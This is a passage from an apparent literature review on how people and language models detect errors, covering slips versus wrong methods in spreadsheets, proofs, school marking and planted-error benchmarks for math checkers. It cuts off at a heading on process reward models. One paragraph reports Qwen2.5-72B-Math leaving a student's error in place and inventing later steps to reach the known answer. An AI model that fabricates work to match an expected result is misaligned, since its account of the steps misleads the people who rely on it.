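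Slips can be just as hard to notice when nothing draws attention to them. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study by Barker in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. If the observer recorded only errors that reached a patient, the count leaves out any that the nurses corrected in time. About 37% of the errors were omitted doses, and 21% were doses that were too large or too small. Barker extrapolated to about 51,000 errors a year in the hospital, where staff had filed 36 reports. The ward had no built-in step for comparing what a nurse gave with the doctor's original order, and staff attributed the resulting symptoms to the patient's illness.

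The diary study behind *Detection of Everyday Errors* has a related problem with its denominator. Sellen asked 75 people to record every error they made during the day and how they detected it. According to Alexander, people discovered 39.5% of the errors from the outcome and 11.2% from the action itself. In 7.6% of cases, something in the world stopped them from continuing, and in 15.6% another person had to intervene. The remaining 26.2% were memory lapses, which Sellen treated separately.

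The diaries include only errors that people noticed. The percentages therefore show how people found those errors, but not what fraction of all their errors they caught or whether slips are easier to catch than mistakes. They do suggest that visible outcomes matter a great deal for finding errors in everyday life. A person who puts salt in their coffee will find out at the first sip, but a wrong line of algebra may have no visible consequence for another page.

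### People inspecting spreadsheets

Someone who checks an AI system's solution is checking work they didn't produce, so experiments where people check someone else's work are a closer comparison than experiments on self-checking. Researchers have run many experiments of this kind with spreadsheets. The program does the arithmetic, so a slip is usually a mistyped number or a formula that points to the wrong cell, and rarely an arithmetic error.

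In *Spreadsheet Errors*, Panko (2000) sorts errors that produce a wrong number into three types. Mechanical errors are slips in typing or pointing. In a logic error, the builder has the wrong algorithm for a formula or expresses the right one incorrectly. In an omission error, the builder leaves out something that belongs in the model. Logic errors are mostly setup or method errors, but some cases of expressing the right algorithm incorrectly are slips.

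In a 1999 experiment, Panko had people inspect a spreadsheet cell by cell. They found close to 90% of the mechanical errors, such as pointing to the wrong cell, when the formulas were short. They found a far smaller share of the logic errors and omissions, and also of the mechanical errors in long formulas, which give the inspector more to read.

Proofreaders show the same effect with even simpler material. According to Panko, they catch about 85–95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but about 70% of those that produce another word, such as "love" for "live". To notice the second kind, the reader has to understand the sentence. Both kinds are slips in execution, so the writer's plan can't explain the difference.

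In the same paper, Panko gives rough detection rates of 85–99% for slips and lapses in spreadsheets, 40–60% for errors in individual formulas and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as wrong requirements or omissions. These figures combine studies of building spreadsheets, in which people corrected their own typing, with studies of testing them, in which people inspected someone else's work. Including people who corrected their own typing may partly explain the very high rate for slips.

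*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) offers a cleaner comparison because it used natural errors. Business students had earlier built spreadsheets projecting two years of income for a company that made microwave slow cookers. They worked from a written description, and the task had a single correct solution. Aurigemma and Panko took 44 of these spreadsheets, which contained 97 errors. They counted each error only in the cell where it originated, and only once if it appeared in both years.

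Other students then inspected one spreadsheet each, knowing it might contain one error, several or none. For each error they found, they had to identify the cell, describe the problem and explain how to fix it. Saying only that the final income looked odd didn't count as finding an error.

Aurigemma and Panko sorted the errors into planning errors (mistakes, in Norman and Reason's sense) and execution errors (slips and lapses).

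| Type of error | Number | Found by inspectors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| Execution | 16 | 11 | 69% |
| All | 97 | 54 | 56% |

The inspectors found a higher share of execution errors than of planning errors, but the comparison is weak because there were only 16 execution errors. If the inspectors had found three fewer of these, the rate would have been 50%, almost the same as for planning errors. Even if every error were an independent observation, a 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −5 to +46 percentage points.

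Some of the paper's counts also don't match. The inspectors found 39 planning errors and 11 execution errors, which makes 50, not 54. According to a note, the researchers couldn't reliably classify four errors. If the inspectors found all four, that would explain the difference but bring the total number of errors to 101. The paper also gives the number of inspectors as 44 in one place and 33 in another. These discrepancies don't change the direction of the gap, but a result this small needs a replication with more execution errors.

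The overall detection rate is better established. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports an average of 60% across nine inspection experiments with more than 1,000 participants. It also cites a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues in which experience with spreadsheets made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors. This partly answers the objection that most participants in these experiments were students. However, the finding concerns experience with the software, and a planning error in an income statement may be much more obvious to an accountant.

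Aurigemma and Panko counted only the real errors that inspectors found, so their results can't show how many correct cells the inspectors marked as wrong. What an inspector knows in advance could affect both the number of real errors found and the number of false alarms. Woods and Cook describe a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney in which anaesthesiologists read about identical care with different outcomes. The anaesthesiologists consistently judged the care substandard when the outcome was bad and acceptable when it was neutral. Similarly, an inspector who knows that a solution's final answer is wrong may be more inclined to find fault with every step, including the correct ones.

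Groups of inspectors find more errors than individuals do, but fewer than they would if each member missed errors independently. Panko puts the detection rate for software inspectors at 40–60% when they work alone and 70–80% in groups. Software teams usually have three to five members, and three independent inspectors who each found half the errors would together find 87.5%. Groups may drop some errors that members had found when they discuss them, or certain errors may be hard for everyone to find. The figures don't separate types of error, so we can't tell from them whether groups mostly miss setup or method errors.

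### Planted errors and inspection software

Inspection programs flag spreadsheet cells that look wrong or risky, and a person then decides whether each flagged cell contains an error. These programs seemed promising in early tests. Aurigemma and Panko describe a 2001 study in which Nixon and O'Hara planted 17 errors in a version of a real company's spreadsheet. Four programs scored between 27% and 84%, and the best did about as well as a human inspector. Nixon, who had planted the errors, judged whether the programs had found them.

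In 2004, Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and compared how well people and programs found them. The 65 people had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years. They found 37% of the errors on average, and 11 programs averaged 27%. The table gives some of the individual results.

| Planted error | People | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Year-2000 date problem | 2% | 36% |
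| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |
| 25 typed in place of the cell name C25 | 55% | 36% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Sums values that it should not | 17% | 0% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Variable left out | 58% | 18% |

The programs did best on a number stored as text, which looks normal on the screen but which software can test for. People were much better at noticing a missing variable or operations in the wrong order. The two partly complement each other, so using both should find more errors than using either alone.

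Anderson's results don't support the simple claim that human inspectors catch slips more often than wrong plans. Inspectors caught a missing variable more often than any other planted error, although Panko's rough figures put the detection rate for omissions near zero. They missed two thirds of the typing errors in the data. An inspector may notice that a formula lacks a term when the spreadsheet has a labelled row for it, but can detect a wrong but believable input only by comparing it with the source. However, each row of the table describes a single planted error, so the error's size or position could matter as much as its type.

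The programs usefully flagged almost none of the natural errors. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run two programs, Excel's built-in Error Check and Spreadsheet Professional, on the same 44 spreadsheets that the human inspectors had received. The students already knew where the errors were and only had to judge whether a program had flagged them in a useful way, giving it the benefit of the doubt. With 97 errors, five students and two programs, there were 970 opportunities for a useful flag. The students recorded five (0.52%), two for planning errors (0.25% of the opportunities for that type) and three for execution errors (1.88%).

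The 0.52% figure makes the programs look slightly worse than they were. A program should flag the same cells whoever runs it, so the 970 opportunities count the same output five times. All five useful flags came from one student, and the two programs never flagged the same error. By that student's judgement, the two programs together found 5 of the 97 errors, or about 5%, still far below the inspectors' 56%.

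Aurigemma and Panko think the difference between planted and natural errors is a likely reason for the poor results. People who plant errors tend to choose simple, well-defined ones, and may not think of the errors that others make without noticing. To plant a realistic set, a researcher would need to know which types of error occur, how often, and how visible they are. Neither Nixon and O'Hara nor Anderson planted many errors involving domain knowledge or missing logic. Of the natural errors in the students' spreadsheets, 84% were planning errors, which may leave nothing unusual in a cell for a program to detect.

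This criticism affects the results for programs more than those for people. Human inspectors found 56% of the natural errors, close to their average in other spreadsheet experiments, most of which used planted errors. Even if the overall rates are similar, the rates for particular types of error could still differ, for instance if planted wrong formulas are easier to spot than natural ones.

A 2008 study by Powell, Baker and Lawson seems to contradict the poor results for software. They inspected 50 spreadsheets from real organisations, first with software and then by reading the remaining formulas. Maps of each spreadsheet's structure accounted for 43% of the errors they found, the tests in Spreadsheet Professional for 35%, and reading for only 17.8%. Aurigemma and Panko had not tested the mapping feature, so their results may understate the software's usefulness.

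However, Powell and colleagues' percentages are shares of the errors found, and nobody knows how many errors the spreadsheets contained. The software also ran first, so its share includes errors that a reader might have found too. The inspectors spent an average of 3.25 hours on each spreadsheet and did not discuss its purpose with its author. Aurigemma and Panko argue that this would make planning errors especially hard to find, and any that the inspectors missed would be missing from the total.

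### Undergraduates reading proofs

Mathematical proofs often involve little arithmetic. The reader has to decide whether each line follows from earlier lines or from accepted facts. The reason a line follows is called its warrant, and mathematicians often leave it unstated. Even if every statement in a proof is true, the proof can fail because one of them lacks a valid warrant.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four student-written arguments for the same theorem. They concluded that the students tended to focus on surface features and had a very limited ability to tell whether an argument was a proof.

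Alcock and Weber (2005), in *Proof Validation in Real Analysis*, tested a single bad inference, from the fact that √n increases with n to the conclusion that √n grows without limit. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because a sequence can keep increasing without passing a fixed value. For example, the terms of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on always increase but never reach 1.

Of the 13 undergraduates who read the argument, six rejected it, and only two of those gave a valid mathematical reason. When the researchers then asked whether the last line followed from the earlier ones, ten rejected it. Several students evidently knew enough to see the problem but hadn't asked themselves whether the last line followed. Woods and Cook call knowledge "inert" when a person has it but doesn't think of it when it is relevant. If that is the main problem, a checker may benefit more from a prompt to justify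 each step than from another lesson in the subject. But a pointed question about one line is also a hint that something is wrong with it, and some students may have changed their minds for that reason.

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of undergraduates and research mathematicians as they judged short arguments. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the algebra. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests that they were trying to work out why one line followed from another.

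These studies support the idea that novices look harder at the algebra than at the inferences. They don't show that novices are better at catching algebraic slips than unwarranted inferences, since a person can stare at an equation without checking it. To compare the two, researchers would have to give the same readers some proofs with an algebraic slip and others with an unwarranted inference, and count how often they missed each. They would also need arguments whose validity or invalidity was beyond dispute, because even the mathematicians in Inglis and Alcock's experiment sometimes disagreed about whether a short argument was valid.

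## Marking student mathematics: error categories, partial credit and automated graders

Teachers who mark mathematics usually want to know why a pupil went wrong as well as where. A pupil who misread the question needs different help from one who forgot to carry a digit. Mathematics educators have therefore sorted errors by cause, and examiners give separate credit for method and accuracy. Both practices depend on telling slips from wrong plans, but interviews with pupils suggest that a written answer often doesn't show which occurred.

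### Newman's five stages

Clements (1980), in *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*, describes a scheme for classifying errors that Newman published in 1977. To solve a one-step word problem, a pupil has to read it, comprehend it, transform it into suitable mathematics, use process skills such as subtraction, and encode the result as a written answer. Newman assigned each error to the first stage at which the pupil failed. She treated carelessness and lack of motivation separately because either can cause a failure at any stage.

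For each stage, the table gives an example, the closest category (slip, setup error or method error), and the share of errors in two groups of pupils.

| Stage | Example | Closest match | Low achievers, grade 6 | Mostly whole classes, grade 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reads "minus" as "minutes" | Setup error | 13% | 2% |
| Comprehension | Answers "15" when the question wants the time 15 minutes after 8:50 | Setup error | 22% | 9% |
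| Transformation | Shares 24 sweets among 12 children by multiplying 12 by 12 | Setup or method error | 12% | 27% |
| Process skills | Subtracts by a faulty procedure | Slip or method error | 26% | 26% |
| Encoding | Writes "93" for "93 cents" | Slip, or neither | 2% | 1% |
| Carelessness or motivation | Corrects the answer as soon as someone asks about it | Mostly slips | 25% | 35% |

The low achievers were 124 pupils in Melbourne who made 3,002 errors on a 40-question test in 1976. Newman and her assistants had each pupil retry every question they had got wrong, then read it aloud, explain what it asked, describe how to find the answer, work through it and write the answer down. Each interview took about two hours. Teachers trained by Clements used the same procedure with 280 seventh-graders, but on a different test, so the two columns can't show how errors change with age. For example,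 only 16 of Newman's 40 questions needed a transformation, and 25% of the errors on those 16 began at that stage.

In Newman's group, 47% of the errors began before the pupil reached the calculation, but those pupils may also have been weak at calculation. A pupil who can't read the word "minus" never gets to show whether they can subtract, and the interviewers didn't go on to find out. First-error localisation has the same limitation.

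Casey, another Australian researcher, avoided this by having interviewers help pupils past each error so they could continue. He gave 120 seventh-graders problems with several steps, and 38% of wrong answers involved three or more errors. Choosing a strategy or skill accounted for 41.3% of all errors, and carrying out the skills for 26.8%. Another 21.0% had unknown causes, including carelessness. If most of those were slips, errors in carrying out skills were about as common as errors in choosing a strategy or skill.

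In Newman's study, pupils repeated over 70% of their errors when they tried the questions again. Redoing a problem is evidently a poor check for pupils who have misunderstood it or learned a faulty procedure.

### A taxonomy for undergraduates

In *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics*, Ford, Gillard and Pugh define 22 codes that a lecturer can write next to an error. They drew on James Reason's distinction between slips, lapses and mistakes, listed the errors they remembered seeing often, and added others from first-year exam scripts. The codes fall into six groups: slips, errors of understanding, errors in choosing a method, errors in using one, errors of proof and errors of communication.

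Suppose a student has to differentiate 3x sin x². The right answer is 6x² cos x² + 3 sin x². A student who writes 5 instead of 6 has made a slip, perhaps by adding 2 and 3 rather than multiplying them. A student who correctly integrates the function instead has chosen the wrong method. One who misremembers the chain rule has made an error of understanding, though in practice this is also a method error.

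Setup errors have no clear place in the taxonomy. It has codes for copying the question wrongly and for making incorrect assumptions, but none for misunderstanding what the question asks. This may be because undergraduate exams often state the task in mathematical terms, so students have less to translate into mathematics.

Whether an error is classed as a slip can depend on who the student is. Ford and colleagues count the wrong expansion of a bracket as a slip, because they expect mathematics undergraduates to know basic algebra. They accept that such an error could reveal a deeper misunderstanding, but a marker generally can't tell. *Can Vision-Language Models Evaluate Handwritten Math?* (Nath, Bathina and colleagues, 2025), which studied school mathematics, classes the wrong expansion (a + b)² = a² + b² as a conceptual error, which is close to a method error.

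### Method marks and accuracy marks

Examiners can't interview every candidate, so they give marks for what is on the page. British exam boards commonly divide the marks for a question into method marks, for a suitable approach, and accuracy marks, for a correct result. Candidates usually need the method mark to earn the accuracy mark that follows it. They can earn some marks, called "follow-through" marks, by working correctly from an earlier wrong result.

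An exam question might ask for the original price of a shirt that costs $80 after a 20% discount, and then for the cost of three shirts at the original price. A simple scheme might give one method mark for dividing 80 by 0.8 or an equivalent step, one accuracy mark for the answer $100, and one follow-through mark for correctly multiplying the student's first answer by three.

| Student's work | Method | Accuracy | Follow-through | Total |
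|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 0.8 = 100, then 3 × 100 = 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 80 / 0.8 = 110, then 3 × 110 = 330 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 80 × 1.2 = 96, then 3 × 96 = 288 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 + 20 = 100, then 3 × 100 = 300 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slip loses one mark and the wrong method loses two. A stricter scheme might also withhold the last mark from the third and fourth students, because their first answer didn't come from a valid method. The fourth student already loses two marks despite getting both answers right, yet many schemes would give full marks to a student who wrote the correct answers without working, because the marker would have no evidence of a wrong method.

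A scheme like this should make method errors easier to catch. The marker has to look for the division by 0.8 as a separate item, so they are less likely to accept a correctly calculated multiplication by 1.2. The scheme also gives the right method to a marker who doesn't remember it. Follow-through marks give credit for valid steps after an error, such as 3 × 110 = 330, which first-error localisation doesn't score.

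The weak point is the phrase "or an equivalent step". A student might reason that $80 is four fifths of the price, so one fifth is $20 and the whole is $100. This solution deserves full marks, but the marker has to recognize that it is equivalent. A marker who only compares the student's lines with the printed method will reject some correct solutions.

### Giving language models the reference solution

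Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, had teachers mark the first wrong step in 1,002 solutions to grade-school word problems. GPT-3.5 wrote these solutions, although the researchers call them student solutions. The solutions come from MathDial, a collection of tutoring dialogues whose creators had the model solve each problem 50 times and kept the most common wrong solution for a simulated student to defend.

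This way of choosing solutions probably favours setup errors. Random slips lead to many different wrong answers, whereas a model that misreads a problem the same way each time will repeat the same wrong answer. The labels are consistent with this. Misunderstanding the question accounts for 28.6% of the errors, an extra or missing quantity for 24.0%, and missing or wrong factual knowledge for 14.0%. Calculation errors that a calculator would fix make up only 12.8%. The rest are unit conversions (5.0%), solutions that reached the right answer and then carried on (7.0%), and errors of other types (8.7%).

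The teachers could see a reference solution. For a tenth of the sample, a second annotator marked the first error too, and their agreement gave a Cohen's kappa of 0.75. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the annotators would have picked the same step by chance about 20% of the time, a kappa of 0.75 means that they agreed about 80% of the time. A model that agreed with the labels as often as a second annotator does would therefore score about 80%.

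Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested six models on these solutions in three conditions. In the first, the model received the problem and the faulty solution. In the second, it also received the reference solution. In the third, it first used the reference to rewrite the faulty solution with as few changes as possible, then looked for the error with the corrected version also provided. The table also shows how often each model solved the problems itself.

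| Model | Solves the problem | Locates the error, no reference | With reference solution | With corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 81.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 61.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 88.8% | 49.1% | 58.0% | 64.2% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 92.2% | 49.9% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 54.5% | 63.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 83.1% | 45.0% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 83.9% | 54.9% | 64.1% | 63.7% |

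Picking a step at random would succeed 18.3% of the time. The reference solution helped five of the six models, by 7 to 12 percentage points, so not knowing the right method was part of the problem. But even the best model located the error in fewer than two thirds of the solutions. Whether a model could solve a problem correctly hardly predicted whether it would find the error in someone else's attempt.

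The corrected version should make the task easy, because the first line that differs from the student's is usually the one with the error. Having this version helped the weaker models most and brought four of them almost level with the best. Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which Alibaba tuned for solving problems, got worse. It often left the student's first error in place and then made up later steps to reach the known answer. In one example Srivatsa and colleagues examined, it could do the faulty step correctly when it solved the problem on its own.

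These results probably understate what newer models can do. All six models tested date from 2024, and the prompt limited their answers to the number of the wrong step, which left no room to recompute a line or reread the problem. Every solution was wrong, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the models would report an error in a correct one.

Srivatsa and colleagues compare types of error by how far the models' guesses were from the true step, though they don't report accuracy for each type. The models tended to pick a step much later than the real error when the student had misunderstood the question, and slightly before it when a quantity was missing or extra. Calculation and unit-conversion errors showed no such pattern.

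Late guesses count as misses. Models may guess late because a wrong setup looks acceptable until it produces a strange result. They may also label errors differently from teachers, since a teacher may place a misunderstanding at the first line that depends on it, while the model points to the line where its effect becomes visible. The comparison also pools every model and prompt, including prompts with the reference solution, so it gives only a rough picture of how well models check work unaided.

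In another analysis, they trained a random forest (a statistical model) to predict whether a language model would locate a given error. Error type had an importance of 7.2%, compared with 17.9% for how closely the reference solution matched the student's work before the error, and 1.1% for whether the language model could solve the problem. The figures don't show which types of error were easier to locate. These importance scores also tend to be higher for features with many possible values, such as a similarity score, than for those with only a few, such as error type.

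### When the student uses a different valid method

A reference solution is less useful when the student takes another route. In *Ask-Before-Detection*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) prepared two correct solutions to each of 200 grade-school problems, one conventional and one alternative. They had GPT-4o produce the alternative by turning the conventional solution into a single mathematical expression, rearranging it without changing its value, and explaining the new expression step by step. A graduate student then picked the best of three versions. The researchers also made four incorrect versions of each solution, each with a different kind of error, which gave 2,000 solutions, a fifth of them correct.

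The models had to identify the wrong step and the type of error, or accept every step if the solution was correct. The table shows the average accuracy of the five larger models, calculated from the published scores.

| Reference solution given to the model | Conventional solutions | Alternative solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 45.5% |
| The conventional solution | 76.3% | 54.5% |
| A solution that uses the same method as the student | 76.3% | 75.9% |

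The conventional reference raised accuracy by 23 points on conventional solutions and by 9 on alternative ones. The gap almost disappeared when the reference matched the student's method. The models may therefore have mostly compared the student's text with the reference, and relied on it much less to understand the problem. A mark scheme that shows only one method could have the same effect on a hurried human marker.

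In one example, a merchant can invest $5,000 in jewellery that will rise by 2.5% or $8,000 in electronics that will rise by 1.2%. The conventional solution calculates both profits, $125 and $96. The alternative solution calculates that the electronics would have to rise by about 1.56% to match the jewellery profit, and since they will rise by only 1.2%, jewellery is better. This solution is correct, but GPT-4o marked its first two steps as calculation errors. The unfamiliar method caused these false alarms, so researchers who classified false alarms by the checker's own labels would wrongly count them as evidence about slips.

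### Handwritten solutions

Most real schoolwork is handwritten, which adds another source of error. Nath and colleagues built FERMAT, a benchmark of 2,244 handwritten solutions, from 609 textbook and competitive-exam problems for grades 7 to 12. They had GPT-4o make a specific change to a correct solution, checked the changes by hand, and paid 43 people to copy out the results with different pens and papers. Like MathDial's, these aren't pupils' own errors, though the researchers based the categories on mistakes students often make.

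The largest category is computational errors (611 solutions), which includes wrong calculations and numbers miscopied from the question. Another 609 solutions have conceptual errors, such as finding an area instead of a volume or using 2πr for the area of a circle. Presentation errors, such as giving a length in kilograms, appear in 429, and notational errors, such as a plus sign in place of a multiplication sign, appear in 255. The remaining 340 solutions contain changes that leave them correct, such as a different letter for a variable.

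The categories only partly match the division between slips and wrong plans. A swapped operator could again be either. The presentation category includes swapping a and b in the quadratic formula, which is more than a presentation error because it can give a wrong answer.

Nath and colleagues tested nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro was the best at detecting errors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.67. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong solutions that the model rejects and the share of correct ones that it accepts, so guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading here because 85% of the solutions contain an error. GPT-4o-mini had an ordinary accuracy of 78% but a balanced accuracy of only 0.55.

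Gemini-1.5-Pro was also the best at locating errors, doing so in 56% of the solutions, and it produced an acceptable corrected solution for 77%. Both results came from a version of the test in which the model first transcribed the image into text. On typed problems, GPT-4 showed a similar gap between locating and correcting errors.

Handwriting explains part of the difficulty. Four of the models located 39–44% of the errors in handwritten solutions and 59–66% when given the same solutions as plain text. A misread digit can make a correct line look like a slip, or hide a real one. Handwriting should therefore interfere more with detecting computational errors than conceptual errors, which often show up in words or in the form of an equation. However, the main results pool all the categories, so they don't show whether the models caught computational errors more often than conceptual ones,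 or whether handwriting changed the difference.

Hints about the type of error helped only slightly. When the researchers told GPT-4o the topic and the exact category of change to look for, its balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.69. An example of a similar error with an explanation brought it to 0.70. If the models had mainly been looking for the wrong kind of error, these hints should have helped more. *VEHME* (2025) introduced an open model for evaluating handwritten mathematics, which outperformed the other open models on the same benchmark but located only 31.9% of the errors.

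### One wrong line, several causes

Clements describes a study in which Marriott looked at how 2,826 pupils in grades 5 to 8 subtracted 586 from 940. They gave 200 different answers, and the most common wrong one was 446. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger in every column gets this answer, since 9 − 5 = 4, 8 − 4 = 4 and 6 − 0 = 6. The written line 940 − 586 = 446 is a calculation error that any calculator would catch, but the pupil may have applied a faulty rule without making a slip.

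Clements describes two similar errors on a question about change from $2.00, where the right answer was 93 cents. One pupil wrote $1.93 because she had learned a faulty way of subtracting. Another wrote 83 cents, but noticed the mistake as soon as the interviewer asked how she had got her answer. The written answers don't show that the first pupil needed teaching and the second only needed to look again. Clements considers inferring a child's thinking from written answers alone to be little better than guesswork.

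An interviewer's guess about the cause of an error, made before the interview, can also be wrong. Clements suspected that a fourteen-year-old boy had put three fractions in the wrong order because he believed a larger denominator always made a smaller fraction. When Clements questioned him, he found that the boy didn't know what the symbol for two fifths meant and had guessed.

The right classification for a study depends on what the study is meant to explain. If checkers catch slips because they can recompute a line, the answer 446 counts as a slip, whatever the pupil was thinking. If checkers miss method errors because they share the solver's misconception, the cause of the error matters, and a child who subtracts the same way would accept 446. Researchers who classify errors from the text alone can test the first explanation fairly well but will often mislabel cases that matter for the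 second.

Mislabelling makes the two kinds of error look more alike than they are. Suppose a checker misses 20% of slips and 50% of method errors, but a fifth of the errors in each labelled group really belong in the other. The measured miss rates will be 26% and 44%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 18. In general, if a share a of the labelled slips are really method errors and a share b of the labelled method errors are really slips, then

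measured gap = (1 − a − b) × true gap.

The agreement Daheim and colleagues measured doesn't help estimate a and b, because it concerns which step was wrong, not what kind of error it was. Two teachers could always agree on the step and still disagree about whether the student had misunderstood the question or lost track of a number.

The formula assumes that a wrong label has nothing to do with how easy the error is to catch. Newman's category of carelessness breaks this assumption, because she treated a correct answer on the second attempt as one sign of a careless error. A researcher who used her labels to compare how often pupils correct their own errors would find a very high rate for careless ones, but much of that result would follow from how the category was defined.

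## Tests with errors planted on purpose

In a planted-error test, a researcher inserts one error of a chosen type into a correct solution and asks a checker to find it. The researcher then knows where the error is and what kind it is, without guessing what a solver was thinking. They can also plant equal numbers of slips and method errors and choose which steps to put them in. Aurigemma and Panko, who studied their students' natural errors, had no such control and ended up with few execution errors.

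Language models make it easy to plant errors in large numbers. In the tests that allow a comparison, models used as checkers have mostly been worse at catching slips than at catching wrong methods or bad inferences, contrary to the common claim that slips are easier to catch. But a planted slip can be harder to see than a planted method error for reasons that have little to do with the kind of error.

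### Nine types of error in word problems

Li and colleagues built EIC-Math, a dataset of 1,800 cases with planted errors. It covers nine types of error, each with 100 cases based on grade-school problems from GSM8K and 100 based on harder problems from MathQA. GPT-4 planted the errors, following a separate rule for each type. For a calculation error, it had to pick a step at random and change the result while leaving the numbers and operators alone. Later steps then used the wrong result, and the final answer had to change too. Human evaluators found that 92.5% of a sample of 180 cases met the requirements.

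The table gives the average scores of six models, including GPT-4, on the four tasks.

| Planted error | Noticed | Located | Type named | Corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 35.0% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 18.8% | 26.3% |
| Missing step | 55.7% | 32.0% | 2.9% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| Counting | 48.2% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 33.5% | 33.6% |
| Unit conversion | 42.8% | 32.3% | 29.8% | 29.8% | 33.7% |
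| Contradictory step | 55.2% | 36.7% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 35.6% |
| Operator | 64.8% | 38.3% | 8.2% | 36.1% | 36.8% |
| Context value (a misquoted number from the problem) | 57.5% | 36.2% | 17.7% | 36.9% | 37.1% |
| Formula confusion | 58.4% | 34.3% | 24.1% | 37.3% | 38.5% |
| Hallucination (invented information) | 60.9% | 40.8% | 43.3% | 37.2% | 45.6% |

Calculation errors had the lowest average, 26.3%. This figure combines four different measures, so it isn't a detection rate. It also gives GPT-4 the same weight as LLaMA-2-13B, a small open model that averaged 8% across all error types.

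The naming task makes the gap between calculation errors and formula confusion look smaller, because the models often label other errors as calculation errors and so are marked correct whenever the error really is one. The six models named calculation errors correctly more often than any other type except hallucinations, but calculation errors had the lowest scores on the other three tasks. Without the naming task, the average is 24.7% for calculation errors and 43.3% for formula confusion, so the gap grows from 12 points to 19.

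A model's score for naming an error type can reflect how often it uses that label. On grade-school problems, LLaMA-2-7B gave the label "calculation" to between 36% and 51% of the errors it classified, whatever their true type. This is partly why it was the only model with a higher four-task average for calculation errors (31.0%) than for formula confusion (14.1%).

GPT-4 judged 68.1% of the solutions with a calculation error to be wrong, compared with 99.5% of those with a confused formula. These figures are averages over all four tasks, since each prompt also asked whether the solution was correct. When the researchers asked only that question, GPT-4 rejected 61% of the solutions with calculation errors in grade-school problems and 66% in the harder ones. For formula confusion, it rejected 99% and 100%. A tendency to reject solutions wouldn't explain this gap, because it would raise the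 figures for both types of error.

GPT-4's main difficulty was detecting errors. In the correction task on grade-school problems, it rejected 59% of the solutions with calculation errors and gave the right answer for 58%, so it could nearly always correct the calculation once it had rejected the solution. This resembles Bertolazzi and colleagues' finding that small models accept arithmetic errors they wouldn't have made themselves. Google's Gemini Pro had the same difficulty across error types. It corrected no more than a quarter of the grade-school solutions when it first had to decide whether they were wrong, but 84% when the prompt named the type of error and so revealed that there was one.

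GPT-4 caught some other kinds of slips well, rejecting 93.4% of solutions with contradictory steps and 95.5% of those with miscounts. A checker can find a miscopied number by comparing it with an earlier line, but to find a wrong product it usually has to multiply. The results therefore fit the explanation that models judge a calculation by how it looks. They describe models from 2023 and early 2024, most of which gave a verdict with little written reasoning.

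### How visible the planted errors were

In the worked examples Li and colleagues use to illustrate their rules, some errors are much easier to see than others. One calculation error changes 168 / 3 = 56 to 168 / 3 = 55, which few readers would notice at a glance. An operator error in the same solution adds 3 to the total of 168 minutes instead of dividing by 3, so the "average" trip takes 171 minutes, longer than all the trips together. In the bedroom-painting example, the solution adds the sides of one doorway and gives the result in square feet. The next two lines multiply to find the areas of a window and another doorway, so a reader could pick out the odd line without remembering either formula.

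The rule that only one step may be wrong creates another clue. In the unit-conversion example, the solution treats an hour as 50 minutes in one step and as 60 minutes two steps later. In the misquoted-number example, a running speed of 10 miles per hour becomes 20 in a single step. A student who really believed that an hour had 50 minutes, or who had misread the speed, would usually repeat the mistake throughout the solution.

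The planting rule removes some of the consistency that helps hide natural setup errors, so it could make setup errors easier to find than they are in real work. Calculation errors could remain about as hard to find, because every later step uses the wrong result and so stays consistent with it.

The results also depend on which model plants the errors. As a check, the researchers had GLM-4, a Chinese model, plant 100 errors of each of three types. The table shows how often GPT-4 and GLM-4 judged the solutions to be wrong, averaged over the four tasks.

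| Planted error | GPT-4 checks, GPT-4 planted | GPT-4 checks, GLM-4 planted | GLM-4 checks, GPT-4 planted | GLM-4 checks, GLM-4 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 68% | 82% | 47% | 61% |
| Missing step | 94% | 95% | 88% | 80% |
| Unit conversion | 99% | 98% | 88% | 88% |

GPT-4 and GLM-4 both caught more of the calculation errors planted by GLM-4 than of those planted by GPT-4. A simpler explanation than models being blind to errors they planted, which could account only for GPT-4's result, is that GLM-4 chose more conspicuous wrong numbers. When GPT-4 was the checker, the gap between calculation and unit-conversion errors was 31 points when one model planted the errors and 16 when the other did, so about half of the larger gap depended on which model planted them.

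### Tests of process reward models

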